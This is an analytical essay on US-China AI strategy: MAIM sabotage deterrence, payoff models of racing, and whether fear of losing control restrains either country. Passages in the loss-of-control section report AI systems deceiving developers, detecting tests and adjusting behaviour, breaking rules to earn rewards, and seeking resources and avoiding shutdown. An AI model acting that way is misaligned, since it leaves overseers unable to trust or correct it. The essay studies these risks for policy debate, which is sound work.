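China would gain little by striking first, because it could not disarm the United States. It is more likely to respond by building more weapons and keeping more of them ready to launch. Americans may read that as aggression, but a larger and better protected Chinese arsenal would also give them less reason to think a first strike could succeed. Lalwani asks governments to be careful when they talk about racing to build a wonder weapon, since a rival may prepare for the weapon they describe.

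The other option for a country that expects to fall too far behind is to attack the source of its rival's lead. Pimpale lists methods ranging from disrupting supply chains to sabotaging the training of AI models and bombing data centres, which would probably start a war. He thinks any such attack would have to come early, because stopping further training no longer closes the gap once the leader has trained sufficiently capable AI.

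## Whether the threat of sabotage makes AI projects mutually vulnerable

A country that fears falling too far behind in AI could try to slow its rival by sabotage. If the rival expects this, it might decide that racing ahead isn't worthwhile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, to recall MAD. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers.

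### The case for MAIM

Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the theory's critics and restated the argument. It has five premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all strategically important tasks, could dominate its rivals and might even be able to disarm them.
2. Rivals could not rely on its promise not to do so.
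3. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its rivals too.
4. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than let it succeed.
5. They could do so, because advanced AI depends on expensive equipment in buildings too large to hide, and most laboratories have weak security.

A state that makes a bid for superintelligence should therefore expect sabotage, and may decide not to try.

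The first premise depends on the gap between American and Chinese AI. If Chinese AI stayed almost as good as American AI, neither country could dominate the other, however advanced both became. Hendrycks and Khoja think a gap could open quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A lead of a few months might then become overwhelming. Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive even very advanced AI, would reject the first premise. Erica Lonergan, writing for Perry World House, cites MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about how AI will affect deterrence.

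Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* more cautiously predicts that MAIM will become the default as governments recognize the possibility. The difference matters because AI projects may already be easy to sabotage even if fear of sabotage isn't yet holding anyone back.

The theory's supporters also recommend ways to make MAIM more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate. They would work out an escalation ladder, a series of responses from mild to severe, so that a small act of sabotage would not look like the start of a war. They would put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspectors, perhaps with the help of AI, would check whether a data centre was running ordinary services or something more dangerous.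 Neither side would protect its projects so well that the other could no longer disrupt them.

### Building a weapon and using one

MAD deters countries from launching nuclear weapons but does not stop them from building more. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands while each deterred the other from using them. MAIM has to deter a country from building advanced AI in the first place.

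*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses a simple example to show why this is harder. Suppose that building nuclear weapons costs 1, and that a country that has them can take 2 from a country that doesn't. If only one country builds, it ends up 1 ahead and the other 2 behind. If both build, neither can take anything, and each ends up 1 behind. Whatever the other does, each country is better off building, but both would be better off if neither built, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to use nuclear weapons under MAD is different, because a country gains nothing by launching if the other was going to hold back. Holding back therefore already suits both sides under MAD, whereas MAIM has to discourage a choice that each side would otherwise prefer.

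The table compares the two in more detail.

| Condition | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | The use of nuclear weapons | The building of a certain kind of AI |
| When the threatening side acts | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| Whether the trigger is visible and discrete | A launch is sudden and usually easy to detect | Progress is gradual and mostly out of sight |
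| Whether the threat survives a first blow | Yes, if second-strike forces are secure | Doubtful, since the first state to get superintelligence might be able to block sabotage |
| What the target would lose | Its society | The project, or perhaps only time |
| Whether carrying out the threat is believable | Fairly, since the victim has already lost cities | More for covert interference than for open attack, which could start a nuclear war |

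Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD effective in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They judge that MAIM clearly lacks four of them, including an unmistakable trigger and a shared understanding of the rules, and that the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not be judged by these conditions, because it works by stopping a project before it succeeds and so does not need forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. They add that the victim does not need to know who was responsible, because a state can fear sabotage from several rivals at once.

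That reply is fair, but it gives up much of the comparison with MAD. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by requiring both sides to be ready to strike first.

A closer nuclear precedent is an attack on another country's weapons programme. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Two other cases look more like the United States and China. President Truman did not attack the Soviet programme even while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet Union held back from attacking China's in 1969. A defender of MAIM could answer that covert sabotage is a much smaller step than bombing. Still, these cases give little support to the idea that a great power will reliably attack another's programme to avoid falling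 behind.

### A penalty no worse than giving up

In an earlier essay, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out that a country loses its AI project whether it stops the project itself or a rival destroys it. If sabotage would leave the country no worse off than stopping, it may as well race and hope to avoid sabotage.

Let *W* be the value of succeeding, *c* the cost of trying, *m* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *K* any further punishment. Racing is better than stopping if

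(1 − *m*)*W* − *mK* > *c*.

Suppose success in the race is worth 100 and racing costs 5. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time and brings no further punishment, racing still has an expected gain of 10 for a cost of 5. Racing would not be worthwhile if sabotage worked more than 95 per cent of the time, or if it worked 90 per cent of the time and brought a further punishment worth about 6.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage could be so reliable. It expects sabotage to delay a project but not stop it for good. The deterrent would then have to come from *K*, which means threatening things outside the AI industry and accepting a greater risk of war.

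The objection is somewhat overstated. A country that chooses to stop keeps its computers for other work and can ask for something in return, while a country that is sabotaged may lose both. But the calculation assumes that stopping leaves a country no worse off than before, and stopping could be disastrous if its rival carries on.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a country determined to race. That country would have to divert money from research to protection. If it also refused to negotiate, other countries would learn what it intended. This would slow a race, which is a more modest result than deterrence.

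A delay might be enough if the rival is close behind. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. By that estimate, a six-month setback would have erased the American lead. But a country only six months behind normally has little reason to fear domination, unless a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous gap in ability. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest when AI progress is very fast, which is also when other governments would have the least time to notice and respond.

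### Knowing when to act

A government that wants to stop a dangerous project has to know it exists. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because a better algorithm can achieve the same result with much less equipment. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. If China bought large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, Washington might also wrongly conclude that China was rushing to build superintelligence.

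The rarer a danger is, the larger the share of warnings that are false alarms. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is close to a dangerous breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies would detect it 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Only about 16 per cent of their warnings would be correct, and a government that acted on every warning would sabotage about five harmless projects for each dangerous one.

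Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely but regard this as a problem with any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They also note that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. Inspections would reduce the uncertainty further, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to accept them.

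MIRI finds this last step circular. A government needs to see a rival's progress before it can make a precise threat, but it would see that progress only after the threat had worked. It could instead back a demand for inspections with a threat unrelated to AI, but the rival would probably treat that as blackmail. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, explain that inspections are hard to accept because military and civilian AI are often almost identical, so an inspector who could tell them apart would also learn a great deal about the host's economy and armed forces.

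Even with good information, a government has to decide how much progress by a rival is too much. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. But companies can hand over research to AI one task at a time, and each task on its own may not look like a provocation. MIRI adds that a model built for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a country could approach the line without intending to.

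Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney argues similarly in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that although NATO has not said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, Russia is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired.

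These examples only partly support the reply. A government gives up almost nothing by leaving another country's power grid alone, so it can easily stay far from any limit. But if it stayed well away from advanced AI research, it would give up much of the economic benefit of AI and perhaps let a rival get ahead. It therefore has a reason to move as close to a vague limit as it can.

### Staying vulnerable on purpose

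Jervis called mutual assured destruction a fact, not a policy. MAIM would have to be a policy, at least after the first few years, because countries could make their AI projects harder to attack by spreading the work across many sites or protecting it better. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take a lot of time and money and to slow the project down. They also want governments to avoid any hardening that looks like preparation for a bid for dominance.

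Governments have occasionally accepted vulnerability by agreement, as the superpowers did when they limited missile defences in 1972. But missile defence was technically difficult, so neither side gave up much protection. Karl Mueller, writing in the Kreps volume, thinks nuclear vulnerability resulted far more from physics than from anyone's willingness to be vulnerable. Mueller adds that the American AI industry has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned, so even a president who wanted to keep it vulnerable might struggle to do so.

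Deliberately weak security also conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of security at AI laboratories, so that rivals can see what the laboratories are doing. But a laboratory that one government's spies can get into may also be open to other thieves.

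Nuclear strategists usually think that protecting weapons is stabilising. Under MAIM, protecting an AI project is supposed to be destabilising, because it might let one side finish building superintelligence. Both views can be correct, because a protected missile mainly threatens a country that attacks its owner, while a protected superintelligence project might threaten everyone else.

### From sabotage to war

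Wildeford and Delaney think a rival could also deter sabotage. The 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, and an open military attack on American soil would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

That choice depends on how they compare the two outcomes. Let *x* be the chance that the rival's project leads to domination, and *s* the share of that danger that sabotage would remove. If domination would cause harm *D* and nuclear war harm *L*, sabotage is worth the risk only if the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below

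*xsD* / *L*.

Suppose China puts its chance of being dominated at 20 per cent, thinks sabotage would halve it, and regards domination as half as bad as nuclear war. It should then accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 5 per cent. If it were certain of being dominated without sabotage, the limit would rise to 25 per cent. A government that takes superintelligence very seriously could therefore run risks perhaps comparable to those Khrushchev ran over Berlin.

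Covert interference carries less risk than open attack. Karl Mueller thinks there must be some level of harm below which nuclear retaliation is very unlikely, although neither side can be sure where that level is. The stability-instability paradox could therefore apply to sabotage too. Attackers who expect to remain anonymous are also hard to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that countries can use limited sabotage to show growing alarm, which gives the other side a chance to stop before anything worse happens. This conflicts with their point that MAIM does not require the victim to know who was responsible. Anonymous sabotage may slow a project, but the victim cannot easily tell whose limit it has crossed or whom to negotiate with. The attacker could claim responsibility, but would then face a greater risk of retaliation.

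If nuclear weapons will keep protecting China whatever the United States builds, American superintelligence does not threaten China's survival, and China has much less reason to risk war to stop it. If superintelligence could disarm China, China's fear of it is justified, but China would have to act while the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. An open attack on AI projects therefore makes sense only to a government that expects nuclear deterrence to fail later and is willing to test it now. Covert sabotage avoids some of this problem, but it is also the kind of attack most likely to achieve only a delay.

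### Delaney's estimate

Delaney tried to put a number on MAIM. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the one that might intervene, and gives each step a probability that depends on the steps before it:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months.
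- If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

The chance of all three is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The same figures also show what happens in the other three-quarters of cases.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose almost all its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
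| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

If China were certain to fear American superintelligence, the estimated chance of success would rise from 25 to 36 per cent. It would instead rise to 42 per cent if either China were certain to act or the United States were certain to back down. The American response matters most because it also determines how dangerous the attempt would be. If the chance of the United States backing down were 30 per cent, the chance of success would fall to about 13 per cent, and the chance that China attacks and the United States presses on would rise to about 29 per cent.

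Delaney describes the three premises as largely independent. He can multiply his estimates even if the premises are related, because each estimate assumes that the earlier premises hold. But independence matters to anyone who estimates the three separately and then multiplies them, and Delaney notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate.

Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, both governments come to fear superintelligence, and the three probabilities are 95, 90 and 90 per cent. In the other, neither does, and they are 45, 30 and 30 per cent. The averages match Delaney's figures, but the chance that all three hold is about 40 per cent. The last two probabilities could also move in opposite directions, because a huge prize might make China readier to attack and the United States less ready to give in. If they were 90 and 30 per cent in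 one future and 30 and 90 per cent in the other, and the first were 70 per cent in both, the chance that all three hold would be about 19 per cent.

A larger problem with using the estimate to judge deterrence is that Delaney's second step requires an attack that actually delays American AI. If the threat alone persuaded the United States not to race, there would be no attack, and the case would not count towards the estimate, although it would be MAIM's greatest success. The 25 per cent is therefore closer to the chance that sabotage happens and works than to the chance that the threat alone is enough.

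### Sabotage as the expected outcome

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to ask what the United States and China would do if each followed its interests. The basic model is a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Both would enjoy the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage.

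This supports the prediction that countries will want to sabotage each other's AI projects, but not the hope that the threat will make sabotage unnecessary. In MAD, both sides keep their weapons and neither fires, whereas in Root's basic game both sides carry out the sabotage. MIRI reports a similar result from tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis between governments. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly. The sample was small, and the players risked nothing by attacking.

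Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is unexpected, because repetition often lets players sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who breaks it. The explanation may be that a lead grows from one round to the next, so the loser might never get a chance to punish the winner. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its developers intend.

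### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others, so that no single moment would give one country absolute power.

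*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise emphasises the ability to survive whatever happens. It recommends that the United States protect its AI industry and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Another analysis from RAND suggests that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they cope better with the risks.

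These proposals have more in common with a secure second strike than MAIM does. A country that can survive its rival's breakthrough and still retaliate has less reason to attack to prevent it. Karl Mueller adds that most measures to protect AI projects do little to increase a country's power to attack others, so they should cause less alarm than new missiles would.

Resilience depends on slow change, which is its main weakness. If one country could leap ahead in months, its rival might not adapt in time, and a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. Mazarr's recommendations also conflict if both countries follow them. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each would know less about the other, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden, heavily protected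 race would cause panic.

But if Mazarr is right about the pace of progress, MAIM is also unnecessary, because no country would face sudden domination. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends mostly on how fast one country could gain a large lead and how well nuclear deterrence would work if it did.

MIRI would keep the threat of force but set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which are easier to observe than a new model's abilities. This would partly solve the observation problem but would delay many useful kinds of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but leave current AI in use.

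### No sign of a doctrine

Neither government is known to have adopted MAIM or a rideout strategy, or to have pledged mutual restraint. In early 2026 Mazarr saw no sign that either side was thinking in terms of a sudden strategic defeat. American officials assumed the United States was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition, in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller points out that China might even be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first and then copy it, in which case sabotage would destroy research that China hoped to use.

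Hendrycks and Khoja reply that analysts in both countries understand the stakes, and that intelligence agencies and cyber forces routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. Such plans may well exist, but they cannot deter anyone while they are secret, just as the Soviet short-range weapons hidden in Cuba could not.

MIRI asked in 2025 why there were no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Supporters of MAIM can answer that no country had yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke such actions. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a forecast, but the claim that MAIM already restrains the United States and China is much harder to maintain, given that Mazarr describes the pace of AI investment in both countries as breakneck.

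## Whether losing control of AI is a danger that restrains both countries

MAIM depends on a rival that is willing to attack, but racing to superintelligence may be dangerous even without one. The country that builds it could lose control of it, meaning the AI acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. If that would be as ruinous as a nuclear war, self-interest might restrain both the United States and China, even if neither could punish the other.

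### Why winning could be fatal

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, begin with two beliefs that supporters of a race already hold. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and governments care above all about survival. They argue that these beliefs count against racing:

1. An AI that could overwhelm every foreign army could also overwhelm the army of the country that built it.
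2. A decisive lead requires AI to improve very quickly, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement leaves little time to work out how to control each new system.
3. A race makes this worse by moving money and researchers from control to capability.

The first step is hard to deny for anyone who believes that superintelligence would defeat any army. The second is weaker because it shows only that speed makes control harder, not how hard control was to begin with. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A government could believe, without contradiction, that superintelligence would defeat any army and would still follow the government's orders.

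*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names loss of control as the third danger, after being overtaken and provoking a war. The paper explains that an AI might not follow orders because developers train it by rewarding its behaviour but mostly can't see the reasons for that behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so an AI could come into conflict with people even if it had no hostility towards them.

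Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it for safety research, before the next one replaces it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to race because a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to make the technology safe. This could work if the lead were large and the government were willing to give some of it up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would be willing, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its developers intend.

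### A danger that falls on both sides

Nuclear deterrence requires an enemy who can retaliate and seems willing to. The danger of losing control of an AI exists without such an enemy, so it doesn't depend on either country making a credible threat. A country also can't escape the danger by disarming its rival or hiding its own AI project.

But an AI that escaped either country's control would threaten both, so a country that holds back avoids only the danger its own project would have added.

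Suppose that winning the race is worth 100, a catastrophe −1,000 and mutual restraint 0. If China holds back, the United States gains from racing at a risk *r* only if

(1 − *r*) × 100 − 1,000*r* > 0,

which means that *r* must be below about 9 per cent. This is the same kind of condition as the one for a nuclear first strike, with loss of control in place of retaliation.

Now suppose that China will race whatever the United States does, that the risk is the same whether one country races or both do, and that losing to China is worth −100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the expected result for the United States.

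| Risk of catastrophe | China holds back, US races | China holds back, US holds back | China races, US races | China races, US holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 0 | −50 | −145 |
| 20% | −120 | 0 | −200 | −280 |
| 50% | −450 | 0 | −500 | −550 |

If China races, the United States does better to race too, even when the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. The catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the United States joins, and joining gives it a chance of winning, so the danger no longer restrains either country.

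Nuclear retaliation does not have this weakness, because a leader can avoid it by not attacking. The closest nuclear equivalent is the fear of being struck first, which secure arsenals mostly remove.

In practice, holding back would probably remove some of the risk. If the risk were 10 per cent with China racing alone, the United States would do better to stay out whenever joining would raise the total above 19 per cent. A government therefore needs to know how much of the risk it would remove by holding back, which is even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

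### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

When the risk is 5 per cent, the table describes a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better to race whatever the other does. At 20 per cent, it describes what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, but race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman think a race is dangerous enough for the trust dilemma to be the right description.

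Holding back can then be the better choice even if a country is far from sure that its rival will do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Holding back is better if the rival has more than a one in nine chance, about 11 per cent, of doing the same. In the table, a government facing a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would need to put that chance higher, above 40 per cent. Inspections could provide some of this confidence, but they would be limited by the difficulty of observing AI progress, which also weakens MAIM.

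Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how restraint can fail. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than a loss of control. It therefore builds, but this decision depends heavily on the last assumption. If a Chinese project would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, stopping leaves a 2 per cent chance of a loss of control and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese domination. The United States should then stop if it thinks a loss of control would be more than 2.25 times as bad as domination.

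People have disagreed about that comparison before. During the Second World War, some physicists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a model in which holding back removes some of the risk. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. A country that pauses to make its AI safe avoids that risk but is less likely to win. For equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race where superintelligence looks clearly feasible, the model's formulas give two thresholds for pausing. If its rival pauses, a country should also pause if a catastrophe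 would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If its rival races, a catastrophe would have to be at least 8.9 times as bad to justify pausing.

If a catastrophe is valued at −1,000 and the prize at 100, the catastrophe is above both thresholds, so a country should pause even if its rival races. But pausing only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent and improves the expected result from −107.5 to about −104, so a slightly more optimistic government would race.

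The model also implies that the leading country should hold back first. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice. It should then pause, even if its rival races, once a catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The country that is behind should keep racing until the catastrophe is 3.7 times as bad, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. By this reasoning, fear of losing control should restrain the United States before China.

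These papers come from a fairly small group of people. Dung is an author of three of them, and two members of Roussel's team work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. This makes the papers' agreement about the size of the danger less informative, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

All of these calculations take the rival's choice as given. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, because a country that holds back gives its rival less reason to race, and one that races may convince its rival that it must race too. Their reasoning is plausible, particularly if China isn't yet racing, as they and Rendall believe, but it is hard to test without taking the risk of holding back.

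### A danger nobody has seen

By the time nuclear deterrence began, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city. Strategists argued about how many weapons would survive an attack and whether a leader would fire them, but not about whether the weapons worked. The fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere was more like the fear of losing control of AI, since nobody had seen it happen. But physicists could calculate that igniting the atmosphere was practically impossible, and nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

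Expert estimates of the risk vary too widely to settle the matter. Roussel and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI is often around 5 per cent. But in a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to the very worst outcomes. In the payoff example, racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 9 per cent, and reasonable experts' estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Two governments could therefore consult different experts and reasonably reach opposite decisions.

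Sceptics have several reasons to doubt the danger. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. AI may also improve slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large threat to humanity's existence or that it posed none.

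Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also note that researchers have already observed AI systems that deceive their developers and systems that can detect tests and adjust their behaviour. They cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards.

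Such incidents make it harder to argue that AI will do as it is told. They are weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop a much more capable system, since people did find and investigate these cases. A government could also accept that the problem is real and still conclude that its own engineers will solve it in time, which no sensible leader could conclude about a nuclear attack on their own capital.

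Better safety research could even weaken restraint, much as missile defence can. In the table, cutting the risk from 20 to 5 per cent makes racing attractive again. Two countries that trusted each other enough to hold back at 20 per cent might both race at 5 per cent and get an expected result of −50 instead of 0. The research would still be worth doing, because the countries might race anyway, and racing would be far safer at 5 per cent. But they would need some other reason to hold back.

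### What the two governments say and do

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Washington on 25 September 2026. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The United States had proposed an alert system five days before the meeting, in talks that left out its controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

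The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name is no evidence that either leader fears superintelligence in the sense used here. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The Chinese government's statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses the term "AI".

President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human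 judgement "firmly in command". The plan includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The strongest Chinese warning came that month from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

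The essay is some evidence that Chinese leaders have considered the danger, but a journal article doesn't commit the government to anything. A country that is behind also has an interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. Not all Chinese companies have been cautious. In late 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

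The most detailed American proposal for restraint came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November, proposes laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

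If the American lead over China is about six months, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025, a single waiting period would use up between a third and a half of it. Aschenbrenner hoped a lead would be used in roughly this way. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic could benefit if the rules were harder on smaller rivals, but Amodei's motives don't determine whether he is right about the danger.

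### Concern without much restraint

Fear of losing control of AI restrains a government if it makes that government give up something valuable it would otherwise have pursued. The September agreement is a poor example of this because neither an alert channel nor an exchange of testing methods slows either country's progress. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building nuclear weapons for decades.

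The agreement suggests that the two governments see some danger in common. Neither benefits if the other loses control of a powerful AI, so each has a reason to help the other avoid it. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This made an accident less likely and left both arsenals in place.

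China appears uninterested in a race to superintelligence, but this may be because its leaders expect more from using AI throughout the economy, or because they lack the advanced chips for a race, rather than because they fear losing control. American policy is also unclear evidence of restraint. The United States has at times loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race but also hard to explain as an attempt to reduce the risk of losing control.

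Trump's reason for resisting guardrails matches the case in the table where China races. If American restraint would only let China take the lead, the danger of losing control gives the United States little reason to stop. Amodei's waiting period is still only a proposal as of early December 2026. It would be much better evidence of restraint if it became law, because American companies would then give up part of their lead for safety.
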